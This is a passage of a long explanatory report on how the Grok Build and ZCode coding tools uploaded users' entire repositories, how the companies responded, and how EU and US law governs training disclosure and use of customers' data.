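An administrator could not easily have blocked the uploads either. In cereblab's saved captures, they went through the same SpaceXAI server as the model's turns, so blocking that server would have disabled the agent. The guide says that companies can block Google's storage address, which it lists only as a backup source for downloading the program, but blocking that address would not have stopped the captured uploads.

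According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, a claim that could not have been literally true even without the storage channel.

### SpaceXAI's response

cereblab published the analysis on July 12. The next day, the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. cereblab repeated the test six times and saw no storage uploads, and the server now returned settings that disabled them. The Hacker News reports that another developer, Peter Dedene, received the same setting. SpaceXAI had made the change from its servers without updating the program, so it could also reverse it that way. A separate analysis found that version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code.

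Also on July 13, SpaceXAI said that people without zero data retention could use /privacy to stop the company from keeping their code and to delete what they had already uploaded. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted".

Two days later, SpaceXAI said that it had turned off data retention by default for all Grok Build users, starting on July 12, and was deleting all the coding data it had kept. It acknowledged that in the "early beta" retention had been on by default for all users who did not have zero data retention.

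On the same day, it published Grok Build's source code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it. Gergely attributes the release to public prodding from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had already published the code of Codex's terminal tool. Willison found remnants of the upload system in the published code, including a function that now always returns an error instead of uploading the session. The company released the code as a single change with no earlier history, so readers could not trace when or why it had added the uploads.

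Published code can help outsiders spot an upload function, but they can't tell from it whether the program people download was built from the same code or what data remains on the company's servers. Researchers could confirm that the uploads had stopped on the accounts they tested, but they had only the company's word that it was deleting the data. Axios noted on July 14 that it was unclear how many users were affected, how long SpaceXAI had stored their data and whether anyone had accessed it. The statements of July 15 did not settle these questions.

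Nobody has shown that SpaceXAI trained on the uploaded repositories. cereblab's captures show that the data left the computer and that the server accepted it, but they could not show whether it was later used for training. Training may still have happened, since xAI's consumer policy broadly allowed the company to use data to improve its models unless the user opted out.

SpaceXAI has since explained its rules more clearly. On July 28, it added a section on Grok Build to its security page (Tech Dev Notes, *xAI Docs*, 2026). That day it also changed /privacy to open the "Coding data, retention, and training" setting (Tech Dev Notes, *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb*, 2026). By October, the company was using the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Security* describes a screen in Grok Build that asks users to let the company retain data "to improve the product and model".

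Users now at least see a question about their data. But the setting appears to combine storage and training, so someone willing to have their data stored for debugging cannot use it to refuse only training. The security page also does not specify which answer, if any, is the default.

The /privacy setting still does not control whether Grok Build sends data. It does not change the switch for uploading session records, and Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026) shows that the September 4 version still had a feature for uploading these records at the end of a turn. There is no evidence that the records contain whole repositories.

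### Was it for debugging?

Musk said that retaining some data helps the company debug problems, which is plausible for part of what Grok Build collected. An engineer may need the code from before and after an agent's turn to reproduce its mistake, and the archives in wetlink's logs were labelled as coming from before and after a turn. Gergely is scathing about the company's conduct but also guesses that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier.

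But Gergely objects that neither secrets files nor a project's history is useful for debugging, and that "some amount of data" is a poor description of whole codebases. Wes Eklund, an Amazon Web Services engineer and self-described fan of Musk's work who had studied the uploads, made a similar point in a reply to Musk. He accepted the need for some session data but thought the tool had collected entire repositories containing sensitive information.

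Gergely's claim about history is slightly too strong, since an engineer might need the history if the agent had made a mistake with Git. That would still not justify collecting it when the user had only asked the agent to reply "OK". SpaceXAI could have waited until something went wrong and then asked for the relevant files, much as Anthropic asks permission before it collects a transcript from Claude Code.

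Gergely concedes that a project's history could help train a model. Past fixes can become training tasks, so the company had a possible reason to want the history. This does not mean the company collected it for that purpose, and its public statements in July did not explain why Grok Build uploaded full repositories by default.

### Comparisons with other coding agents

cereblab also tested three rival tools, according to The Hacker News. Claude Code and Codex sent the files they opened but no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent no bundle while idle, but a usage limit interrupted the test with a realistic task, so the result for Gemini is incomplete.

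A later test did not contradict this. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports three runs of a newer version of each tool. None of the nine runs sent a marker or a git bundle. The largest upload outside the model's channel was about 400 KB of usage measurements from Codex, with no file contents. All the runs used one prompt, one computer and the default settings.

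Grok Build was the only tool tested that uploaded a whole repository, but the others may do so under different conditions. One captured bundle proves that a tool uploads repositories, while finding none shows only that the tool didn't upload one with that version, account and task. SpaceXAI stopped Grok Build's uploads without changing the program on users' computers, and a company could start uploads the same way after its tool had passed the test.

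## ZCode's encrypted workspace uploads

Two months after cereblab exposed Grok Build's uploads, a developer who publishes as ferstar found that ZCode was also packaging and uploading whole repositories. ZCode is the desktop coding app of Z.ai, a Beijing AI company formerly called Zhipu. The app encrypted each package so that only Z.ai could open it, which kept the code's owner from checking its contents. Z.ai said the uploads were for a feature that indexes a repository and writes a guide to it.

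### An archive that failed to upload 564 times

ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, describes clearing space on a laptop and finding a 313 MB encrypted file in ZCode's folder. A status file next to it showed that ZCode had packed 345 MB from a commercial project, labelled the package a full snapshot, and tried 564 times to upload it. The repository took up 10 GB in all, but ZCode had left out the dependencies.

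ZCode had also saved an unencrypted list of the 42,411 files in the snapshot, so ferstar could work out what they were:

| Part of the snapshot | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of large files, such as images | 196.1 MB | 56.8% |
| Recorded versions of the project | 102.2 MB | 29.6% |
| Log of the user's local Git actions | Under 1 MB | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | About 46 MB | 13.4% |

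The first three rows come from the folder where Git keeps a project's history. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), an article on whether the uploads were legal, notes that this folder can hold internal server addresses and the names of unpublished branches, as well as deleted passwords. ZCode also packed some of its own global settings files.

ferstar reverse-engineered the program to find out where the snapshots went. Before each upload, ZCode requested permission from Z.ai's server, which returned a size limit, an encryption key and a signed upload form. ZCode then sent the archive directly to Z.ai's storage on Alibaba Cloud, which notified Z.ai when the archive arrived.

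The 313 MB archive never reached the server, apparently because it was too large. *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), a detailed account on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the router's records confirmed the archive had not left the local network. But the server accepted a snapshot of a small public repository. That snapshot covered 538 files in only about 15 KB, or less than 30 bytes per file, which is too little to hold the full text of ordinary files. It proves that Z.ai was receiving snapshots, but it is weak evidence of how much they contained.

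Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) cites another user, the maintainer of a related open-source project, who checked 12 workspaces and found 10 uploads that the server had confirmed. Three file lists on the same machine included Git history files of 21.5 to 63.9 MiB, but it is unclear whether the snapshots they describe were among the 10 confirmed uploads.

ZCode took a snapshot before each prompt the user sent and when it ran a task to update the repository guide. One of ferstar's sessions recorded 62 snapshot events. When ferstar deleted the 313 MB file, ZCode built a new one within about half an hour and resumed trying to upload it.

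### Two settings that did not stop the uploads

Two switches in ZCode looked as if they might prevent this. ferstar checked in the code of version 3.12.3 what each one did:

| Switch | What it controlled | Did it stop the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience optimisation | Whether Z.ai could train on the user's data | No |
| Repository snapshot indexing | Whether the server indexed snapshots it had already received | No |

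ZCode loaded its upload component whenever the user was logged in, without checking either switch. Another user's report on Z.ai's public feedback page supports this finding. It describes the server accepting snapshots that contained the full Git folder while the indexing setting was "false". As a remedy, ferstar locked the snapshot folder through the operating system so that ZCode could not write to it.

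Z.ai said that its data optimisation programme, which mainly concerned training, was off by default. A new user's code was therefore not included in the programme, but it could still be uploaded to Z.ai's storage.

Users could not have learned this from the privacy policy either, which covered the text, files and code that people submit in conversations but did not mention snapshots of a whole workspace. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to explain clearly what personal data they will process, why, and for how long, and to collect only what they need for that purpose. DoNews doubts that silently uploading a whole repository meets that standard. The law would apply to the names and email addresses in a project's history, but much of a company's code is not personal information. For that code, DoNews points to trade secret law and argues that an employee who accepts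 a consumer privacy policy has no authority to give away the employer's secrets.

### How encryption hid the upload from its owner

ZCode used a standard method called envelope encryption:

1. ZCode compressed the files into one archive.
2. It generated a random key and encrypted the archive with it. The same key would also decrypt the archive.
3. It encrypted the random key with a public key from Z.ai's server. A public key can lock data but cannot unlock it.
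4. It uploaded the locked archive along with the locked random key.
5. Z.ai could recover the random key with the matching private key, which never left its servers, and then open the archive.

Someone who intercepted the upload, or broke into the Alibaba storage without also getting the private key, would have obtained only unreadable data. That protection is worthwhile for confidential code, but the code's owner could not read the upload either, because ZCode kept no usable copy of the random key on the computer.

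This extra layer of encryption would also have hidden the markers that cereblab used to expose Grok Build's uploads. ferstar knew what the snapshot contained only because ZCode had left the file list readable. If ZCode had encrypted or deleted that list, a user would have had to alter the program to see what it was packing.

Z.ai could have protected the archive while letting the user open it too. ZCode had the random key in step 2, so it could have encrypted a second copy of that key with a key belonging to the user.

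ferstar argues that if the snapshots were meant for restoring earlier work, the keys would have stayed with the user, and that a key only the server can use has one purpose, "making sure the server can read your code whenever it wants". That goes slightly too far, since a server that writes a guide to a repository has to be able to read it. The argument is much stronger for restoring earlier versions, which requires no access by the company. A company can even host a project's history without being able to read it. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Encrypted Git Services*, present a design for this that works with existing Git platforms.

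### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised in its official user group on the afternoon of September 18, the day ferstar's analysis appeared. According to 凤凰网科技's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), the company traced the problem to a feature called code repository indexing. The feature was supposed to build an index on the user's computer to help restore sessions, return to earlier versions of the code, and produce a Repo Wiki, an AI-written guide to the repository. Generating a wiki page could trigger an upload. Z.ai said that it wrote the page in the cloud and then immediately destroyed the uploaded data. The feature was on by default after its launch, which Z.ai said affected "some users". The company gave every user an extra reset of the weekly usage allowance.

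Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, a report for The Next Web, objects that Z.ai called this a fixed problem but described something it had deliberately built. The explanation also doesn't cover everything ferstar found. Generating a wiki doesn't explain why ZCode took a snapshot before every prompt, including prompts from people who had never asked for a wiki. The server also can't restore an earlier version of a project from a snapshot Z.ai has destroyed, so either the uploads played no part in restoring earlier versions or Z.ai kept some of them longer than it said.

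The next day Z.ai released version 3.14.0, which removed Repo Wiki and the upload code. ferstar examined it and found that the upload component no longer started and the server no longer offered permission to upload. 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) reports a further test in which the new version did not scan the whole repository, build an encrypted package or upload one. ferstar has no stake in clearing Z.ai, so this is good evidence that the uploads stopped. But it applies only to the version tested, and Z.ai has been releasing several versions a month, according to Bitdoze.

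On September 21, Z.ai published ZCode's source code. Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that the repository, like Grok Build's, lacks its earlier history and has only two recorded changes. Z.ai still offers a closed version, with discounts and free usage that users of the open version don't get, according to 古月 (2026) in *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波*, a report in the business magazine Caijing. Many users therefore have a reason to keep using the closed version, which outsiders cannot fully inspect.

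### What an empty storage folder proves

Z.ai promised it had kept none of the code and had never trained on it. It also invited two organisations to check its clean-up. 凤凰网科技's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026) reports their findings as Z.ai published them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found no data in the Alibaba storage area that had received the snapshots. NSFOCUS, a security company, confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and everything in it, and found no remaining way for the new version to send snapshots.

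These checks are more than SpaceXAI offered for Grok Build. But as 吕 (2026) points out in *一个313MB加密包，撕开智谱等AI编程工具安全暗门*, an empty storage area shows only its current state. It doesn't show how long a snapshot stayed there, who had access to it, or whether anyone decrypted it or copied it elsewhere. The published findings also don't show how many snapshots remained when the clean-up began. If Z.ai had destroyed every upload immediately, there should have been almost none.

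Some of these questions could be answered with access logs, which only Z.ai can produce. Z.ai promised a full assessment report and, according to 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议* (2026), said it would publish code security audits every month. The full reports were still unpublished on September 24, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

The number of people affected is also unknown. ZCode had more than a million users by mid-August and about twice as many a month later, according to an analysts' report that 古月 cites. Nearly 400 developers joined groups seeking redress. Some wanted refunds, while businesses wanted to know whether their code and passwords had left their own systems.

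One of those businesses, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, makes office software for other companies and now has to answer to its own customers. It says the dispute concerns six workspaces, the largest 410 MB, and has asked Z.ai for access logs and proof of deletion. It has also asked whether its data went abroad, because some of ZCode's network traffic pointed to a Singapore entity. 财新网's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026) reports that Z.ai disputes the company's allegations.

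Chengming also questioned the fix, having detected uploads in the early hours of September 18. Those uploads came before Z.ai's apology that afternoon, so they do not show that uploads continued after Z.ai said they had stopped.

### What the feature needed

An assistant that works on a large project has to find the relevant code, and an index is a reasonable way to do that. It is harder to say how much of the project the company needs to receive.

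A guide to a repository mainly describes the current code. The repository's history could help explain why the programmers made certain choices, but Z.ai's Repo Wiki feature did not use it. According to the official documentation that DoNews consulted, the feature did not read Git files, dependencies or caches, and sent only filtered code as needed. By Z.ai's own description, then, 86.6% of the snapshot that ferstar examined was not needed to write the guide.

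Restoring earlier work requires old versions, which the user's computer already has. Version 3.14.0 no longer has the upload code but still creates checkpoints locally, so the old versions can stay on the computer. Cursor also keeps its agent's checkpoints on the user's computer, and records only the files that the agent has changed.

The index and the guide are different, because a company may have to process some code on its servers to produce them. Cursor, for example, uploads code to build its index, but after the first upload it compares file fingerprints to find which files have changed. Each file's fingerprint is calculated from its contents, and each folder's from the fingerprints inside it. If a folder's fingerprint is unchanged, Cursor can skip everything in the folder. Editing one file therefore causes a small upload instead of a new copy of the project.

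An index could also stay on the user's computer, where the agent would search it and send only the passages the model needs. Writing the guide with a cloud model would still require uploading code. But according to Novaknown's description of ZCode's documentation, users started that process by clicking "Generate wiki". An upload at that point would have been easy to justify if it was limited to current code and preceded by a clear notice. Writing the guide does not justify uploading the full history, or uploading anything from people who never clicked the button.

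### From indexing to training

Nobody has shown that Z.ai trained on the snapshots. Z.ai denies doing so, and the published findings of the two outside checks cover the storage area and the app, not Z.ai's training data.

The company would have had a use for the snapshots. 古月 notes that developers of coding models compete for real engineering data that they can lawfully use and whose results they can check. The histories in the snapshots could have supplied such data, as Grok Build's uploads could. But this motive doesn't show that the company trained on the snapshots, which would have had the same contents if an engineer had carelessly packed the whole folder.

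A company can still easily reuse data it collected for one feature for another purpose, because it already has a copy. ZCode's training switch only limited what Z.ai was allowed to do with users' code after it was uploaded, and did not prevent the upload. Immediate deletion would have been a much stronger safeguard, because Z.ai could not later train on code it no longer had, provided it had made no other copy.

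Z.ai has also promised a zero-data-retention option for its model platform, according to *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* (Li, 2026). The option covers calls to Z.ai's models but excludes services that need short-term storage, such as file management, and Z.ai may still keep data for 30 days or more where the law requires it. ZCode uploaded the snapshots separately from any model call, so the option would probably not have covered them.

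## Disclosure rules in the European Union and the United States

Companies choose their own privacy settings and defaults, but the law limits how they may use customers' data and what they may leave undisclosed. In the European Union (EU), companies must publish a summary of the data they trained a model on, and data protection law restricts training on personal data. The United States has no general federal privacy law. US regulators rely mainly on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and California has its own training-data law.

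### What the EU's template asks about user data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. General-purpose models can handle many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have to write the summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the requirement took effect.

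Section 2.4 of the form covers user data and has two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the company trained the model on "data from user interactions with the AI model (e.g. user input and prompts)". The second is whether it used "data collected from user interactions with the provider's other services or products". A company that answers yes also gives a general description of the services and ticks the kinds of data, such as text or images, but any further detail is optional.

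The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so a company can't leave out chats just because it used them late in training. But neither question about user data mentions ratings or reward models. Suppose a company trains a reward model on a million rated conversations, then uses its scores to train a chatbot. The sensible answer is that the chatbot was trained on user data, since the conversations shaped it even though it never processed them in training. But the company could argue that it trained only the reward model on user data. The form also has a separate section for other sources, which include labels from paid annotators and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". A company might report customers' ratings there instead.

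Data from another company's users goes in a different section of the form. xAI published its summary for Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Cursor was still a separate company then, so the Cursor workflow data used to train Grok 4.5 probably belonged in the section for private datasets from third parties. In that section, a company has to name a dataset only if it is publicly known, and can otherwise describe its content in general terms.

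A company that keeps training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would significantly change its contents. A model retrained every five hours, as Cursor's Composer was in March 2026, could go through about 870 versions in six months. The form does include a question about whether training continues after the stated cut-off date.

### Opposite answers from OpenAI and Anthropic

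OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answer the first question differently:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on interactions with the model | No | Yes |
| Trained on interactions with other services | Yes | Yes |
| Services described | Products "such as ChatGPT, and Codex" | Chats and coding sessions, with no products named |
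| Feedback mentioned under user data | None | Thumbs and feedback buttons |
| Kinds of user data | Text, images, video and audio | Text |

OpenAI probably took the question literally. It dated the summary September 2, the day before it released GPT-6 Astra, so customers had not yet used the model. Anthropic dated its summary on the day it released Opus 5 and still answered yes. It may have counted its employees' use of internal versions, which it mentions, or customers' chats with earlier Claude models.

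Both companies say that they may train on customers' chats, so readers can learn little about their practices from the difference. Someone who read only OpenAI's first answer would be misled. OpenAI also applies the summary to all later releases of the model, so it will have to change that answer from "No" if it trains one of them on customers' chats with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic discloses more about feedback. It also lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of its training data, but does not say whether the preferences came from customers, annotators or other AI models. OpenAI says its use of interactions is subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Readers have to follow a link to a help article to learn that a thumbs rating overrides an opt-out.

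Both companies also use "may" where they could have said what they did. OpenAI, for example, says it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", although it had already trained that model.

Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that Meta and xAI also reported training on user data. The makers of several open models, including Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, said they did not. Google answered only three of the form's six questions about sources, and its missing answers can't be counted as "no".

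### How the EU enforces the summaries

Companies were slow to publish summaries. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any that followed the template, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by August 7, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. The count of 46 is preliminary, partly because closely related models can sometimes share a summary.

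The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. In its evaluation *GPT-5.5* (2026), the lab marked each section separately. OpenAI's user data section for that model scored 74% for transparency and 50% for usefulness, slightly better than the summary as a whole. The lab's main objection was that OpenAI had spread the description over several linked pages. In its evaluation *Claude Opus 5*, the lab noted that Anthropic did not list the services from which it collects user data.

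These grades measure only how well a company filled in the form. Outsiders have no access to the training data, so they can't check whether the company's answers are true.

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

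Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright law. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The requests Euractiv describes concerned copyright and security, not training on customers' chats.

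The AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the company trained on particular content. However, an employee who knew that a company had wrongly answered "No" could report it through the Office's whistleblower channel.

Individual users also learn little about their own data from the summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers readers who want details about personal data to each company's privacy statement, which is covered by data protection law.

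### When data protection law allows training on feedback

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about any identifiable person, so it applies to many chats and to code repositories that record who made each change. Its principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect such data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

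Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a blood test, and a year later the company decides to train on old chats. Purpose limitation makes the new use hard to defend, because the user wanted an explanation, the data is sensitive, and the company hadn't mentioned training. The principle would be much less of an obstacle if the company had announced the training beforehand. It would also make it hard for a company that collected a repository for debugging, as SpaceXAI said it did with Grok Build, to reuse the personal data in it for training.

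The stated purpose also has to be reasonably precise. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's regulators gave "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of wording that is too vague. Anthropic says it uses /feedback reports from Claude Code for "improving products and services", which is not much clearer.

A company also needs a legal basis for training. If it relies on consent, the user has to take an active step. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A training switch that is on by default, as in Claude's 2025 pop-up, is therefore weak evidence of consent.

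Companies that train by default usually need to rely on legitimate interest instead, which involves three tests:

1. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as making its model more accurate.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. Users' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. Much depends on what users could reasonably expect.

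Improving a model easily passes the first test. The second is harder to pass if volunteers or paid annotators could supply enough data. The third depends on what users expect, which varies with the kind of feedback. Users who give an answer a thumbs-up expect the company to see the rating but may not expect it to train on the rest of the chat, and users who move the mouse while reading don't expect the movement to count as a rating.

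When a company relies on legitimate interest, users have a right to object, and the company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh their interests. This right is narrower than an ordinary opt-out because users must give reasons related to their own situation. A later click on a thumbs icon probably does not withdraw the objection, since many users do not know that the click shares the whole conversation.

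Data about health, religious beliefs and sexual orientation has stronger protection. A company cannot rely on legitimate interest alone to use it, and usually needs explicit consent or another specific exception. People mention such things in ordinary chats, so a company that trains on chats by default has to find and remove this data or risk breaking the law.

### Ireland's case over Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the GDPR against many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2024 the commission took the social network X to court over Grok.

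X used its EU users' posts to train Grok from May 7 to August 1, 2024, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. Users could opt out through a setting, but training was on by default. The setting also covered their conversations with Grok, although the regulator's case concerned only public posts.

The regulator applied to the Irish High Court on August 8, arguing that the matter was urgent because the training put users' fundamental rights at risk. X promised to stop using the posts. On September 4 it made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

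The regulator quickly got X to stop the training, but the court never decided whether it had been lawful. In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into that question and whether X had been open enough about the training. It has apparently not published a decision. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry, which concerns sexualised images made with Grok, not its training on posts.

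Meta had more success in Germany. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop the company from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced its plan in advance and offered users a way to object. The court ruled in urgent proceedings, so its decision did not settle the law for the whole EU.

Neither case settles whether companies may train on chatbot feedback. A chat is more private than a public post, which counts against the company. But chatbot users know that an AI company is receiving their messages, whereas people who posted on X years before Grok existed could not have expected their posts to help train it.

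### The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024

The Irish regulator also asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a common position. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) considered when a model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interest can justify developing and using a model, and what happens if the training was unlawful.

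The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis if the company passes the three tests. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* (Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues) says that companies welcomed this but had hoped for more practical solutions.

The EDPB suggested measures that could help a company pass the balancing test. For example, the company could offer an unconditional opt-out from the start, and wait a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. Waiting is easy for a company that releases a model twice a year, but it conflicts with on-policy training, which needs fresh data. In a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, users would have almost no time to object before their sessions changed the model.

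The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A reward model might meet this standard more easily than a chatbot because it returns a score instead of text. But that would not make the chatbot anonymous, and the company would still need a legal basis for using conversations to train the reward model.

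Regulators can fine a company that has trained a model unlawfully, or order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model. The EDPB left the choice to national regulators, who have to consider each case separately.

The opinion did not examine sensitive data or whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Both issues are central to training on chats. The EDPB's newer draft guidelines, published in July 2026, concern data that companies scrape from the web, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. Users would still have a right to object.

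### Consent for reading files on a user's device

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for website cookie banners, also covers programs that read files. Article 5(3) requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their device or accesses information already there. It makes exceptions only for transmitting a communication and for what is "strictly necessary" to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

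This rule protects the device, so it applies even if the files contain no personal data. It could cover source code that the GDPR does not. A company also cannot rely on legitimate interest under this rule.

The exception for requested services should apply when a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, because the agent has to read the relevant files. The exception would be hard to apply to an upload of the whole repository after the user has asked only for the reply "OK", as happened with Grok Build. It also would not cover a program that read extra files so that the company could train on them, because the user asked only for a bug fix.

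The ePrivacy rule applies when a program takes information from the device, whatever the company does with it afterwards. A company that collects files without the required permission breaks the rule even if it promises not to train on them. If an agent needed a file to do its job, the ePrivacy rule does not determine whether the company may later train on it. That depends on the company's terms and, if the file contains personal data, on the GDPR.

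The EDPB interprets "access" to include cases where a website's code instructs the user's browser to send information back. Under this interpretation, a chatbot company that recorded mouse movements to train a reward model would probably need consent. Regulators have mostly applied the rule to cookies and similar trackers, so its application to coding agents is largely untested.

### The FTC on quiet changes of terms

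In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. In February 2024, it published *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*, which warned companies not to rely only on a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms to disclose that they have started training AI on customers' data.

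The FTC had taken this position long before chatbots. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, but it rented that information to marketers and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this for data it already held. In 2023 the FTC made a similar complaint against 1Health, a genetic testing company.

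The warning concerns changes that are both hidden and retroactive. It applies poorly to the changes in Claude's and Copilot's terms, since both companies announced them in advance. Wheeler notes that Anthropic also emailed users the main points. Claude's change did apply to old chats, but only if the user resumed them. The FTC could still object to a pop-up whose design leads people to accept training without noticing, but it would have to show that the design was unfair or deceptive.

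The 2024 post is also nonbinding. It describes how the FTC might apply an existing law and does not require companies to ask for consent or explain their training in any particular way. The FTC's leadership has since changed. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying the order burdened innovation. That case was about fake reviews, not training data, but it suggests that the FTC is now less likely to act against AI companies than it was in 2024.

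### Orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, which offered a photo storage app. Everalbum used faces from customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. This resembles the reuse of data from a chatbot or coding tool. According to the FTC, Everalbum also misled customers about when face recognition was active and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts.

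Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data it had collected without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly from its users' photos. The FTC imposed a similar requirement in 2022 on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission.

A company that had to delete only the data would keep most of the benefit of training on it. Requiring the company to delete the model too removes that benefit and gives it a stronger reason to check its permissions before training. But the penalty can be disproportionate. If the company lacked permission to use 100 of the ten million conversations in a training set, it would have to delete a model that had learned almost everything from lawful data.

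An order like Everalbum's would require a company to delete a reward model trained on data it had obtained wrongfully. Whether the company would also have to delete the chatbot is less certain, because the chatbot learned from the reward model's scores and not from the data itself. The words "in part" could extend the order to the chatbot, but the company might argue that the connection is too remote. These orders came from settlements, so they do not bind other companies or show how a court would decide.

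### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, including those used for fine-tuning. The law applies to systems released or substantially changed since January 1, 2022.

The company has to cover 12 points. They include:

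- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what kinds
- whether they include personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- when the company collected the data, and whether collection continues

A company that trains on chats containing personal information therefore has to disclose that its datasets contain it. Unlike the EU's form, the law has no separate question about customers' interactions, so a company could describe the source as "user data" without saying whether it meant prompts, ratings or whole repositories. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair competition.

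xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the sources and size of its datasets were trade secrets, and that forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation. It also said that the law violated its freedom of speech and was too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally, and did not accept that the information would be useless to consumers.

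That ruling left the law in force but did not decide the whole case. Four months later, xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5, which slightly weakens its argument because it shows that the company can publicly describe the kinds of sources it uses. But the two laws require somewhat different details, so xAI could still claim that some of California's requirements go too far.

The published documents can be careless. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, modelrepublic reports that the title of Anthropic's AB 2013 document still contained the word "DRAFT". The blogger also ran the document through an AI detector, which labelled it entirely AI-generated. Neither finding shows that the information is wrong.

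### What privacy policies tell users

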